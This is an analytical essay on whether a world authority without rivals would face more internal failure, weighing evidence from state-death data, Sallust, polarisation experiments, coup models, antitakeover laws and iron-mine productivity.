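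Decolonisation also changed the average. Dozens of new states joined the international system after 1945, many with small administrations and borders drawn by colonial powers. Suppose there are 50 robust old states with an internal hazard of 0.3% a year. Ten fragile states with a hazard of 0.6% then survive because of the norm, and another 100 states with the same 0.6% hazard become independent.

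| States in the average | Average internal hazard, per year |
|---|---|
| 50 robust old states | 0.30% |
| With 10 fragile states that conquest would have removed | 0.35% |
| With 100 new fragile states as well | 0.51% |

The average rises by 0.21 percentage points although no state has become more fragile. If the hazard of conquest had fallen from 0.7% to zero over the same period, an analyst who compared only the averages would calculate a substitution fraction of 0.29 when the true figure was zero. Most of the error comes from the new states.

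Researchers could exclude the new states, but that might hide real substitution. A country that became independent in 1960 never experienced the territorial pressure that, in Tilly's account, would have strengthened it. The few old states left in the sample had mostly built their armies and tax systems before the norm against conquest existed.

The end of empire may also have caused wars directly. Wimmer and Min argue in *From Empire to Nation-State* that a change in the institutional form of states is a major cause of war. If so, the transition caused some of the violence in new states, and that violence would have occurred even if their neighbours had still threatened them. A world authority that had just replaced a system of separate states might face a similar danger.

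Safer borders could really have increased the risk of break-up in one way. Fazal and Griffiths (2014), in *Membership Has Its Privileges*, used data on secessionist movements from 1816 to 2011 and found that secessionism became significantly more common after 1945. They argue that changes in security, economics and norms made independence more attractive. A small new country no longer needed a large one to protect it from invasion. But more movements do not necessarily mean more break-ups, and a province leaving a world authority could not count on other states to protect it.

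A singleton would be more like a state that was already strong when it lost its enemies than like a newly independent one. *The Virtues and Vices of Fixed Territorial Ownership* (Atzili 2007) describes fixed borders as a blessing in regions of strong states, where they promote peace and cooperation, and largely a curse in regions of weak ones. Thies asked whether strong states would eventually decay too, and read the remarks on Argentina and Israel in Atzili's book as suggesting that they would. Atzili replied that the norm of fixed borders probably does little harm to states above a certain threshold of strength, because their bureaucracy and legitimacy can sustain themselves, but called this a hunch that needed further study. The hunch is encouraging for a singleton that inherits a capable administration, though the eight decades since 1945 may be too short to reveal slow decay.

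### Lemke's wider count

Fazal's definition excludes many of the failures that matter most here. When Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, no other country took over its foreign policy, so the state did not die in Fazal's sense. *How States Die*, by the political scientist Douglas Lemke (2025), does count it as a death. Lemke treats any state-like body that controls a populated territory as a state, whether or not others recognise it. His definition therefore also covers what he calls territorial contenders, such as Somaliland and rebel groups that keep a government out of part of its territory.

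In summarizing the book, Lemke writes that a state's strength is not related to its death and that victories do not go with longer survival. Defeat does matter, since one chapter, *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), shows that buffer states are more likely to lose wars, which contributes to their higher risk of death. Gleditsch mentions the book's arguments about conflict strengthening states, which may seem to support the idea that war makes states last longer. Those arguments are compatible with Lemke's findings if war strengthens some states without making them less likely to die.

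For Atzili's argument, this means that weakness could lead to civil war without making the state more likely to end. Fazal also found only a tenuous relationship between power and survival, so the result does not depend on Lemke's unusual definition. Even if losing its rivals weakened a world authority, its lifespan might not shrink in proportion.

In the chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), Lemke studies only the developing world and finds that state death became less likely after 1945 only for territorial contenders. Fazal's result for recognised states did not hold there. Surprisingly, a norm among sovereign states seems to have coincided with greater safety for territorial contenders, which it was not meant to protect.

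Two explanations could account for the lack of a fall among recognised states. Conquest may already have been rare among the developing countries that had recognition before 1945, so the norm had little to remove. Or conquest may have declined while other deaths, such as rebel takeovers, increased by about as much, which would give a substitution fraction close to 1. To choose between them, researchers would need death rates for each cause, before and after 1945. Lemke's definition would make this easier than Fazal's, because it includes cases in which a territorial contender replaces the government. It would still leave out most coups, since the officers behind them rarely control territory of their own. Gleditsch asks whether a change of regime by a group without territory should count as well.

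### What the record allows for the substitution fraction

A rough estimate can be made from break-up and collapse alone. An average of about 150 states over the 80 years since 1945 gives roughly 12,000 state-years. If other causes had fully offset the 0.34-point fall in the annual rate of conquest, about 41 more states would have ended. A short list of internal deaths since 1945 contains only the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia and Somalia, a rate of about 0.03% a year.

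The earlier period looks similar. Sixty-five states over 129 years make about 8,400 state-years. Gran Colombia, the Federal Republic of Central America and Austria-Hungary broke up in that time, a rate of about 0.04% a year. On these counts the substitution fraction is close to zero, with a statistical uncertainty of about 0.15 in either direction because there are few cases. Even with ten internal deaths after 1945 and none before, the fraction would be only about 0.25. The illustrative institution would then have an internal hazard of 0.475% a year and a 38% risk of failure within a century, compared with 26% under simple deletion.

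These figures probably understate the problem. Other countries kept recognising Somalia after its collapse, and no neighbour annexed its land. Thies wrote in 2012 that "Somalia" then amounted to the presidential palace, the airport and the port. The norm that prevented conquest also kept failed states formally in existence, so a list of states that disappeared is a poor guide to how many stopped governing. If the list also included countries whose government lost control for years, it would add Lebanon and Congo to the later period, and Russia after 1917 and China under the warlords to the earlier one.

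Civil war figures cannot fill the gap. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Global Conflict Trends* shows that 29.9% of countries were experiencing major political violence in 1992, the peak year. This proportion depends on how long wars last as well as how often they begin. If 2% of peaceful countries enter a civil war each year and the wars last five years on average, about 9% of countries will be at war at any time. If the wars last fifteen years, the same 2% rate puts about 23% at war. Hironaka's argument about prolonged wars suggests that longer wars could account for part of the peak. Most countries also survive their civil wars, so the number at war does not show how many failed.

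Internal failure, as defined, includes coups and revolutions, and once these are counted, the record since 1945 gives no useful range for the substitution fraction. Suppose governments fell in these ways at 3% a year before the norm existed. A change of a tenth in that rate between the two periods, which could easily come from how historians classified the cases, would be 0.3 percentage points. The rate of conquest fell by 0.34 points, so the substitution fraction would change by 0.3/0.34, or about 0.9, which is almost the full difference between no substitution and complete replacement.

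## Judging whether factions and coups increase when an enemy is gone

The idea that factions and coups increase when an enemy is gone is more than two thousand years old. Counts of state deaths since 1945 are too coarse to show whether coups and revolts became more common as conquest declined. Political scientists have tested parts of the idea by measuring how a foreign enemy affects hostility between parties, the loyalty of armies and the outbreak of revolutions.

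### Sallust on Rome after Carthage

In *The War with Jugurtha*, the Roman historian Sallust traced Rome's party strife to the destruction of Carthage, its great rival, in 146 BC. Until then, he writes, the Senate and the people governed together with moderation, because "fear of the enemy preserved the good morals of the state". Once the fear had gone and wealth was plentiful, the nobles began to abuse their position and the people their liberty. The nobles were better organised, so a few men came to control the treasury, the provinces and the public offices. Generals shared the spoils of war with their friends, while powerful neighbours drove soldiers' families from their homes. Open conflict began when some nobles turned against this arrangement.

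The argument would work even if fear of Carthage never made anyone virtuous. Suppose nobles and people had opposed interests all along. As long as Carthage might destroy the city, each side stood to lose more from a divided Rome than it could win from the other. After Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, a faction could press its advantage without risking conquest.

The order of events fits the idea that factions and coups increase when an enemy is gone. In 133 BC, thirteen years after Carthage fell, a group of senators killed the reforming tribune Tiberius Gracchus, and by 27 BC the rule of Augustus had replaced the republic. But an institution with a constant internal hazard of 0.3% a year has a 30% chance of failing within the 119 years between the fall of Carthage and 27 BC, so the fall of the republic would be unsurprising even if the end of Carthage had changed nothing. Sallust himself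 names a second cause, wealth, which arrived at the same time.

Rome also continued to fight foreign wars. Paleo‐Paz (2023) notes in *‘Where Civil Blood Makes Civil Hands Unclean’* that Sallust thought the war against the African king Jugurtha worth recording because it was the first time anyone challenged the arrogance of the nobility. Here, a foreign war coincided with worse strife at home. Sallust could reply that Jugurtha never threatened Rome itself.

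A more basic objection is that Sallust seems to have thought Romans prone to faction from the start. Paleo‐Paz shows that he dated the start of the trouble earlier in each successive book. In *The War with Catiline*, decline begins only when the general Sulla returns from the East, decades after Carthage fell. In *The War with Jugurtha*, it begins as soon as the fear of Carthage ends. In the *Histories*, his last work, Romans are prone to conflict from the outset because of a permanent flaw in human nature. *Cycles of History*, a conference paper, argues that he held this darker view all along and idealised early Rome in the first book to make Catiline look worse by contrast.

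Sallust credits fear with keeping the peace in both versions of his account. In the later version, Romans were united while they feared the Etruscans, and patricians and plebeians came into conflict when that fear passed. Romans united again against Carthage and then fell out again. Several episodes are better evidence than one, but they all come from a single historian making a moral argument, partly about events more than four centuries before his time.

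The cyclical version also implies a worse outlook for a world authority. A state that falls into faction may reunite when it meets a new enemy, as Rome did, but a world authority would have no new enemy to reunite against.

### Coser's condition

The sociologist Lewis Coser argued in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956) that an outside threat unites a group only if its members already think the group worth preserving and see the threat as aimed at all of them. Otherwise it can divide the group, as seems to have happened in Lebanon and Congo.

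If Coser was right, the effect of losing an enemy should depend on how cohesive a group already is. A group too divided for the enemy to unite has no wartime unity to lose. A very cohesive group might lose a little unity, with little effect. The danger would be greatest for a group just cohesive enough to rally against an enemy but too divided to stay together without one.

The condition is difficult to test because researchers may be tempted to judge how cohesive a country was by whether it united or split under threat. A fair test needs a measure of division taken before the threat appears.

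### Speeches, polls and a survey about China

Researchers have such measures for the United States, where many scholars blame the end of the Cold War for the growing hostility between Republicans and Democrats. The timing fits, but in the same period Southern states also moved towards the Republicans, income inequality rose, and new rules in Congress rewarded party discipline. For *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), the political scientist Rachel Myrick therefore ran three studies that do not rely on comparing eras.

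The first used speeches in Congress between 1873 and 2017 about thirty countries that had at some point triggered a security crisis for the United States. For each country and each session of Congress, Myrick trained a program to guess a speaker's party from the words of the speech. An accuracy of 50% means the two parties talk about the country in the same way, and 100% means their language never overlaps. Accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower in sessions with a crisis, which is consistent with threats uniting politicians. Allowing for trends that affected all countries at once reduced the difference to 0.8 points, which is on the edge of statistical significance. Crises seem to have reduced the differences between the parties' language in the past but not recently, although this change depends on a handful of crises before 1940.

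In the second study, on public opinion, Myrick used 1,457 Gallup polls to measure the gap between how supporters of the president's party and of the opposing party rated the president. During a crisis the gap narrowed by 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations. By the next poll, usually a week or two later, half of this effect had gone, and the rest could have been due to chance. Crises that turned violent had a somewhat larger and longer effect. Domestic politics mattered far more. An increase of one standard deviation in congressional polarisation was associated with a widening of 0.75 standard deviations in the gap.

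The third was an experiment with 2,500 American adults in June 2019. A fifth of them, the control group, read nothing. The others read a summary of real intelligence findings about the threat from China, which Myrick attributed either to nonpartisan experts or to the Trump administration. Among those who read the expert version, the gap between Republicans and Democrats over whether China was a threat was a third of its size in the control group. Among those who read the Trump version, it was twice as large as in the control group, and the partisan gap over using military force against China also roughly doubled, growing by about nine percentage points.

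The report had little effect on how the two parties' supporters felt about each other. People in the control group rated their own party 53 points higher than the other one on a scale from 0 to 100. Reading about China reduced this difference by one to three points, a statistically insignificant change, and describing China as a threat to American values made no difference.

A repeat of the experiment in September 2023, with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, added a version that attributed the warning to President Biden. This time, supporters of both parties became more willing to take a hard line on China even when the warning came from the other party's president, and no gap between the parties on policy widened significantly. Most Americans in both parties already saw China as a threat by then, which may be why a partisan source no longer put people off. But hostility between the parties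 did not fall on any of four measures.

Both experiments therefore indicate that a shared enemy can bring people's views of that enemy together without making them like one another better. *Us And Them* (2025) reports a series of survey experiments in which even vivid foreign threats did not reduce polarisation by themselves, but could do so when people also learned that leaders of both parties agreed about the danger. This resembles Coser's condition, with agreement among politicians in place of cohesion among the public.

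Real events since then look much the same. In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, an interview about the war with Iran, Myrick (2026) observed that a large majority of Republicans supported President Trump's actions and a large majority of Democrats opposed them. Congress has stayed more united on defence spending, sanctions and technological competition with other great powers.

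### What a common enemy does to rivals at home

A threat could strengthen people's attachment to their country and still leave domestic rivalries intact. Nicholas Sambanis and Amber Hye-Yon Lee found this pattern in an American experiment, according to PoliSciData's *External Threat Increases National Identity, But Mostly by Fueling Outgroup Hostility*. People who read about an external threat identified more with the nation, but mainly by becoming more hostile to foreigners, and their attachment to their party did not systematically weaken. If national unity consists largely of hostility to an enemy, it might fade when the enemy is gone, or people might redirect the hostility toward others in their own country. The experiment did not remove a threat, so it can't show which would happen.

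A common enemy can even make rivals at home less willing to work together. In *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis*, Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) had 1,670 Republicans and Democrats each read an article about ancient drawings, Fourth of July celebrations, or a joint threat from Russia, Iran and China. Participants then estimated what percentage of recent immigrants had been to college, earning more for accurate answers. Next they saw a very different estimate, supposedly from a supporter of the other party but actually from a bot, and could revise their own.

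Reading about the common enemy made no significant difference to Democrats, but Republicans became less willing to learn from a bot posing as a Democrat. They also identified more strongly as American without feeling any closer to Democrats. Midway through the study, American forces killed the Iranian general Qassim Suleimani. Republicans who took part afterwards were even less influenced by the bot, whichever article they had read. People who signed up before and after the killing may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from randomly assigning the articles.

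An enemy may also be unnecessary for cooperation. ProSocial World (2017) describes an experiment by Jordan and colleagues in which players could contribute to a common fund. Players cooperated more when their group had a shared target, and competition with another group added nothing to this effect. A world authority could set shared targets without an enemy. But the players were strangers in a short game, so the experiment is weak evidence about provinces that disagree about taxes or religion.

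### Adding a threat is not the reverse of removing one

All of these experiments added something to a world that already contained many threats. The people in Myrick's control group had already heard of China, so the experiment changed how much they were thinking about it but did not change the danger itself. When an institution loses its last rival, the danger itself disappears permanently for everyone.

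The effects may also take very different lengths of time. The effects of warnings wear off within weeks, and even the unity that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 was brief. Myrick notes that within two years, the partisan gap in presidential approval and the partisanship of speeches about foreign adversaries were both the greatest yet recorded. If unity fades this fast while the enemy is still there, there may be little unity left to lose when the enemy disappears. But the armies, taxes and habits of compromise that people built up over decades of danger could also take decades to decay, and no survey experiment would detect this.

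Yugoslavia is a better comparison because it lost a threat rather than gaining one. For most of the Cold War, its republics had reason to fear the Soviet Union. Myrick mentions Sekulic's account, in which losing that threat led to the country's dissolution. But Finland and Austria also lost a powerful Soviet neighbour at about the same time, and neither broke up. This difference fits the idea that losing an enemy is most dangerous for countries held together partly by fear. Yugoslavia's economic crisis and the deep disputes between its republics could also explain the difference, and more simply.

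Myrick suggests that the theory may work better for small states and for states next to a hostile power than for the United States. Surveys of 897 South Koreans and 504 Israelis offer little support for this. Both countries face serious enemies, yet the further apart ideological groups were in how they perceived the threat, the more hostile they were to each other. This is a correlation, and people may have disagreed about the enemy because they already disliked the other side.

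Polarisation is also a poor measure of the internal hazard. American parties have grown steadily more hostile to each other for several decades without a coup or a break-up. Estimating how many more institutions would fail without an enemy requires knowing how much hostility rises and how much a given rise adds to the risk of failure. Evidence on opinion covers only the first, so evidence on overthrows is more useful.

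### Coups in wartime and under lasting threat

Coups are common enough to study statistically. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, nearly 9% of all changes of national leader. In dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the leadership changes that broke the country's own rules.

War seems to protect governments from their armies while it lasts. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, used event history models, the same family of methods as the hazard calculations in earlier sections. They found that the risk of a coup falls when a country is in an enduring conflict with another state, and found no sign that war raises it. They argue that a long conflict closes off many of the ways elites plot and carry out coups. McMahon and Slantchev note that Arbatli and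 Arbatli found fewer coups even during international crises.

Taken alone, these findings suggest that coups would become more common in a world without war. But Kim (2018), in *International Conflict, International Security Environment, and Military Coups*, separates the effect of fighting from that of prolonged danger. Wars and armed clashes made coups less likely, as in the other studies, but a chronically threatening environment made them more likely.

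Kim's distinction between living among dangerous neighbours and fighting them matters because a world authority would do neither. Suppose, as an invented example, that having dangerous neighbours raises the risk of a coup by 30% and that fighting halves that risk. A state that fights in one year out of ten then has an average coup risk about 24% higher than a state with no rivals. Having rivals would lower its average risk only if it were at war more than about 46% of the time. Kim describes wars as infrequent and often short, so the added risk from dangerous neighbours could easily outweigh the reduction from fighting, but this depends on the relative size of the two effects.

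Countries in dangerous regions may have more coups for other reasons, such as poverty or a history of military rule. In that case, removing their neighbours would not reduce the risk of a coup.

War may also postpone coups without preventing them. Goemans found that defeat leaves a leader more exposed, so officers who shelve a plot during a war may go ahead with it after the war ends. A study that compares wartime with peacetime would then record fewer coups in wartime and more in peacetime, even though the war had only delayed them.

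### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to defend a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. On the usual view, a serious foreign threat makes coups more likely because it forces the ruler to build a powerful army. McMahon and Slantchev argue that this view overlooks how the threat affects a general's reasons for seizing power, since whoever takes over must then face the enemy.

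In their model, a ruler gives an army some amount of resources, m, and a general decides whether to stay loyal. The ruler's own defences have strength 1. An outside threat of strength T then arrives, and whoever is in power has to defeat it or lose everything. If the general is as competent as the ruler, the army beats an opponent of strength x with probability m/(m + x). Holding power is worth 1, serving the present ruler is worth b, and attempting a coup costs c. The expected payoffs are:

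Loyalty: b × m/(m + T)

Coup: m/(m + 1) × m/(m + T) − c

The general therefore prefers a coup when

m/(m + T) × [m/(m + 1) − b] > c

The part in square brackets is the general's gain from trying to take power rather than serving the ruler. The fraction before it is the chance of surviving the outside threat to enjoy that gain. A stronger enemy lowers this chance, and if the enemy is strong enough, no coup is worth attempting.

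Suppose the army's resources are 4, loyal service is worth 0.4 and a coup costs 0.1.

| Strength of the outside threat | Chance of defeating it | Payoff from loyalty | Payoff from a coup | The general's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20% | 0.08 | 0.06 | Loyalty |
| 4 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.30 | Coup |
| 0 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.70 | Coup |

With these numbers, the general switches sides when the threat falls below 12. In this example of hazard substitution, an army that was safe to keep while a powerful enemy stood at the border becomes dangerous when the enemy collapses, even though neither the army nor the general has changed.

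Without an enemy, however, the ruler in this example can still keep the general loyal by cutting the army's resources from 4 to 1, or by appointing a general for whom loyal service is worth at least 0.7. More broadly, McMahon and Slantchev find that a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always keep the army loyal with some combination of benefits and limits. Coups occur when the ruler and the general disagree about the threat. If the ruler prepares for a large threat and the general knows that it is small, the army is stronger than the danger justifies.

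The uncertainty that causes coups in the model could persist under a world authority, even though everyone would know that the last foreign rival had gone. The model's "external" threat includes any danger from outside the government, including rebels at home. A general who commands the troops in a restless province may know far better than the capital how weak the rebels are.

An army may also be harder to keep loyal when it faces rebels than when it faces invaders. McMahon and Slantchev describe Michael Desch's theory that civilians control the army best when the main threat is foreign and worst when it is domestic. They find it unclear why the two kinds of threat should differ so much in their effect, and in their own model both deter a general equally.

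Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* offers a possible reason. An army can betray a ruler by staging a coup or by standing aside during a popular revolt. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have less reason to fight for the old one. A foreign conqueror would be much more likely to disband the army. If so, the remaining threats to a world authority would be ones that its generals could let succeed without much risk to the army, and the deterrent effect of a threat would be weaker than in the table.

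Cutting the army could provoke a coup. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni argue that soldiers may block a transition to democracy because a new democratic government cannot promise to keep paying them once it no longer needs them for repression. Soldiers whose last enemy had surrendered would have a similar reason to worry. McMahon and Slantchev doubt the argument because no government can disband an army overnight, and the lasting danger of a coup gives it good reason to keep paying the soldiers. To avoid a coup, a government might then have to keep an expensive army with little to do, at least for some years.

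*International Conflict, Military Rule, and Violent Authoritarian Breakdown* argues that military rulers are more likely to give up power peacefully in a dangerous region, because they know that the country will still need its army and that they will remain influential. Military rulers of a world authority would have no foreign enemies, so they would be less sure of remaining needed and influential, and might use violence to stay in power.

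The model is simple and assumes that every general would seize power if success were certain, though many officers would not. It explains why wartime coups might be rare, as Talmadge and Piplani found. It is harder to reconcile with Kim's finding that lasting threats make coups more likely, unless long periods of uncertain danger are when rulers and generals disagree most about how large an army the country needs.

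### Regimes hardened by conflict

In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that some of the most durable dictatorships last partly because they began in violent conflict. Revolutionary governments such as those in the Soviet Union, China and Cuba attacked powerful interests at home and abroad, which brought on civil wars, invasions or lasting foreign hostility. The governments that survived had a united leadership, a loyal army and few organised opponents left.

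Part of this pattern could be a selection effect. Conflict destroyed some revolutionary regimes early, including the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, which fell to the Vietnamese invasion of 1978. The survivors may have been unusually strong from the beginning. If so, the early conflicts revealed their strength but did not create it, and facing an enemy would not strengthen an ordinary government.

Meng and Paine's *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* explains the durability of regimes founded in rebellion differently. During a long war, rebel leaders have to delegate control to their commanders to win battles. After victory, the leaders and commanders can trust one another's promises to share power because they have a history of working together, so the commanders have less reason to stage a coup. On this account, the experience of fighting together makes the regime durable, whether or not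 an enemy remains.

Both explanations imply that the benefits of conflict can outlast the conflict. An authority that had just defeated its last rival might have a cohesive leadership and generals who trusted it. But this advantage depends partly on personal memories and friendships, so it would weaken as the victors died. A study that followed the authority for only twenty years could miss an increase in coups that came with the next generation. An authority formed by treaty, without a war, would not have this advantage.

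### Wars that bring governments down

The evidence on lost wars points the other way. *War and the Fate of Regimes* (Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller, 1992) examined all participation in international wars between 1816 and 1975 and found that violent changes of regime that began at home were related to a country's role in the war, its outcome and its costs. Defeat and heavy losses made a government's overthrow more likely.

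War can also weaken a government without defeating it. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), Theda Skocpol compared the revolutions in France, Russia and China. Each monarchy was trying to keep up with stronger or more modern rivals, and needed more money and deeper reforms than its landed elites would accept. The resulting crisis paralysed the state, and peasant revolts completed the collapse. Wars with Britain helped bring France close to bankruptcy, and Russia's government fell during the First World War.

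These revolutions count as internal failures, but without rivals some would have happened later or not at all. Peace would not necessarily have saved every one of these monarchies, because the landlords and the angry peasants would still have been there. In Skocpol's account, foreign competition triggered revolution in countries that already had serious weaknesses.

This effect and Sallust's can both be real, and the total depends on their relative size. Let w be the share of internal failures that would not occur without rivals, because they result from lost wars, war debts or foreign support for rebels. Let g be the factor by which all other internal failures become more frequent once fear of an enemy no longer restrains factions and officers. The internal hazard without rivals is then

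0.3% × (1 − w) × g

| Share of internal failures caused by rivals (w) | Growth in the rest (g) that keeps the internal hazard at 0.3% | Growth in the rest (g) that cancels the whole benefit of losing rivals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| One-third | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| One-half | 2.0 | 6.7 |

If rivals cause a third of internal failures, and the other internal failures become 30% more frequent once the rivals are gone, the internal hazard falls from 0.3% to 0.26%, for a substitution fraction of about −0.06. Sallust would be right that faction increases when the enemy disappears, but the institution would still be less likely to fail from internal causes than before.

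Nobody has measured w. It is probably larger for revolutions than for coups, because most of the 260 coups took place in countries that had not just lost a major war. It could also be larger for states that compete with much stronger neighbours, as Russia did, than for the strongest state in a region. A future world authority would presumably come from among the stronger states.

### Where the direction of the effect is known

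A weak state that keeps losing expensive wars almost certainly has a lower internal hazard once its rivals disappear, because defeat and war debt cause some of its internal failures and it has little wartime unity to lose. Poland-Lithuania, whose rivals helped to block reform, would probably have benefited too.

The direction is also fairly clear when a government has a large army and its powerful enemy suddenly collapses. The risk of a coup should rise until the government reduces the army or gives the officers enough reason to stay loyal. This prediction rests mainly on the logic of the guardianship model and on the finding that wars suppress coups.

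In a rich democracy with hostile parties, such as the United States, losing an enemy probably has little effect on how the parties treat each other, since gaining one has so little effect. A federation that people support mainly out of fear may well be more likely to break up once the enemy is gone, but Yugoslavia is only one case, and its break-up has other explanations.

A world authority does not fit neatly into any of these groups. If it came to power by defeating its last rival, it would begin with a very large army and no foreign enemy, the conditions under which the model predicts the most danger. But it would avoid the effects of defeat, and its leaders might trust one another after a long struggle. Later it could shrink the army, and it would never again go into debt fighting another state.

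The direction of the effect could therefore change over time. Suppose the internal hazard is 1% a year for the first ten years and 0.2% after that. The risk of failure is 9.5% over the first decade, about three times the 3.0% expected at a constant 0.3%. Over a century it is 24.4%, slightly below the 25.9% from simple deletion. Losing its rivals could thus appear to have made the authority more fragile when judged after ten years, but less fragile when judged after a hundred.

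## Judging whether institutions without rivals become complacent or stagnate

Even without factions or coups, an institution that has lost its rivals could decline through complacency or stagnation. A complacent institution performs familiar tasks with less care, as when a government stops inspecting its grain stores. A stagnant one develops no new capacities, as when the same government never learns to treat a new crop disease.

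Neither complacency nor stagnation ends an institution by itself. A government that lets its siege guns rust loses nothing if there are no enemy cities left to besiege. Losing a capacity raises the internal hazard only if some remaining danger requires it. The increase depends on how often that danger strikes and how much deadlier it has become. Suppose a severe famine strikes about every fifty years and destroys a well-prepared institution one time in twenty. Famine then accounts for 0.1 percentage points of the illustrative internal hazard of 0.3% a year. If the grain stores run down and the chance of destruction rises to one in five, famine accounts for 0.4 points and the internal hazard doubles to 0.6%. The substitution fraction is then 0.43.

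Stagnation does harm only when the dangers change, since old defences still work against old threats. A world authority that invented little might face fewer new dangers, because many of them come from new technology. But it would still face some, because diseases evolve and climates shift even without new technology.

### Hanson's examples of rot

In a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson worries that a world government would rot. He contrasts systems that renew themselves with systems that decay. Life on Earth as a whole accumulates innovations, while individual organisms age and die. Hanson asks which kind of system a world government would resemble. The answer depends partly on why the decaying systems decay, and in most of his examples the cause is not a lack of rivals.

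Software becomes tangled as programmers add features and adapt it to new hardware and customers, whether it has many competitors or none. Programmers can restructure a large system to make it flexible again for a while, but its owners almost always eventually replace it with one written from scratch.

Rulers can sometimes repair a tangled legal code without needing a competing legal system. The emperor Justinian had Roman law restructured and simplified in the sixth century. Napoleon later adapted the result, and European conquests helped spread it around the world.

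Firms and empires are poor evidence that isolation causes decay, since most of the ageing firms had competitors and most of the fallen empires had enemies. Concentrated industries are better evidence, and Hanson cites research in which innovation drops sharply when very few firms dominate an industry. His nuclear power example is about regulation. Nuclear power's costs rose even though it competed with coal and gas, and Hanson blames strict, globally coordinated rules. The example is still relevant to a world authority, because if a bad rule applied everywhere, no country could try a different one.

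In most of these cases, rivals replaced the decaying system but did not slow its decay. If government works the same way, losing its rivals would not make it decay faster. But it could decay further before anything stopped it, because no successor would be ready to replace it.

Two other posts by Hanson consider a government that is too competent. *Dangers of Competent Governance* suggests that weak governments in the past left room for competition, which kept cultures adapted to their circumstances. *Beware Competent World Govt* argues that a world government of any existing type probably wouldn't last long, but that one based on futarchy, Hanson's proposal for choosing policies with betting markets, might last much longer. If its goal were to preserve itself while pleasing its residents, it could block new rivals while cultural change shrank a comfortable population towards extinction.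 The internal hazard of such a government might stay near zero for centuries and then rise steeply when too few people were left. The posts offer this as a possibility and give no evidence of how likely it is.

### Managers protected from takeover

Companies provide better evidence than analogies because researchers can often tell when a threat to them was removed. In a hostile takeover, an outsider buys enough shares to control a company against its managers' wishes and may then dismiss them. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed laws that made this harder. The laws barred a buyer from merging with the company or selling its assets for three to five years unless the board had agreed in advance.

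Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used the fact that these laws cover companies registered in a state, wherever their factories are. For example, two New York factories might belong to different companies, one registered in Delaware and the other in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first company's managers gained protection, but both factories faced the same changes in New York's economy. Comparing many such factories separates the effect of the law from the effect of local conditions.

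In the protected companies, production workers' wages rose by about 1% and white-collar wages by about 4%. Productivity declined, and the return on capital fell by nearly 1%. Managers closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, so the companies stayed about the same size. If managers had mainly wanted to run bigger companies, the companies should have grown. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers may prefer a quiet life, in which they put off hard decisions and pay more to avoid conflict with workers.

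Competition for customers seems to have prevented much of this. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, studied the same thirty laws. Return on assets fell by 1.5 percentage points in the least competitive fifth of industries, but by only 0.1 points in the most competitive fifth. Wages and overheads rose only where competition was weak. So one source of pressure can substitute for another. A world authority would have neither outside buyers nor competitors, so the 1.5-point fall is the closer parallel. But the average return in the sample was about 7.4%, so an average company would still be profitable after losing 1.5 points.

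The laws may also have made less difference than these studies assumed. American courts had already approved the "poison pill", a device that dilutes a hostile buyer's stake by issuing rights to the other shareholders. Managers who could use it were fairly safe without a new law. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, showed that a law's effect depends on a company's existing defences and on court decisions. Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, repeated the usual comparisons using newer statistical methods designed for laws that take effect at different times, and found little evidence of a consistent effect.

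Baker's result weakens the case for the quiet-life hypothesis but gives little support to the opposite view. If managers were already safe from takeover, the laws removed very little threat, so the data cannot show how managers behave when a real threat disappears.

### Iron mines that gained a competitor

The opposite happened around the Great Lakes, where a protected industry suddenly faced a rival. For nearly a century, only local mines supplied the region's steelmakers with iron ore, because shipping it from elsewhere cost too much. In the early 1980s, steel production slumped in Europe and North America, ore prices fell, and Brazilian mines began offering ore in Chicago for substantially less than the local price.

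Schmitz (2005) found in *What Determines Productivity?* that output per hour of work in the American and Canadian mines doubled within a few years of facing Brazilian competition, after hardly changing in the previous decade. The Canadian mines also produced 60% more ore from the same amount of materials. Together, the American and Canadian mines drove the Brazilian competition out of the region.

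Most of the gain came from dropping wasteful rules. Machine operators had not been allowed to make even simple repairs. They had to wait for repair staff, who were divided into almost thirty job categories and could do only the jobs in their own category. At many mines, repair workers made up about half of employees. The mines' own studies found that for every five operators allowed to help with repairs, two repair workers were unnecessary. At Minnesota's largest mine, the share of repair workers fell from about half to a quarter.

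Schmitz found that selection, here the closing of the worst mines, explains little of this improvement. The surviving mines became more productive with much the same technology as before. Schmitz also mentions an earlier comparison of national industries, in which productivity rose sharply in the countries whose mines came under pressure and changed little in Australia and Brazil, where mines faced little or no pressure.

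This is the clearest evidence that organisations without rivals can waste a great deal for a long time. It also suggests that the waste need not be fatal. The mines wasted labour for decades and stayed in business. When the threat came, they recovered in a few years, although a quarter of Minnesota's mines were mothballed during the crisis. A complacent world authority could likewise recover from a slow decline in tax revenue, but it might not have time to recover in an epidemic.

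Owners could also force such changes without pressure from a rival. In July 1986 the new owners of Robe River, an Australian iron mine, abruptly abolished similar rules, although the Australian industry was not in crisis. The union and the regional government resisted, and the mine shut down for short periods. Within five years production had risen by about 75% and output per worker had tripled. But no other Australian mine followed for many years, so reform without a rival seems to have depended on unusually determined owners.

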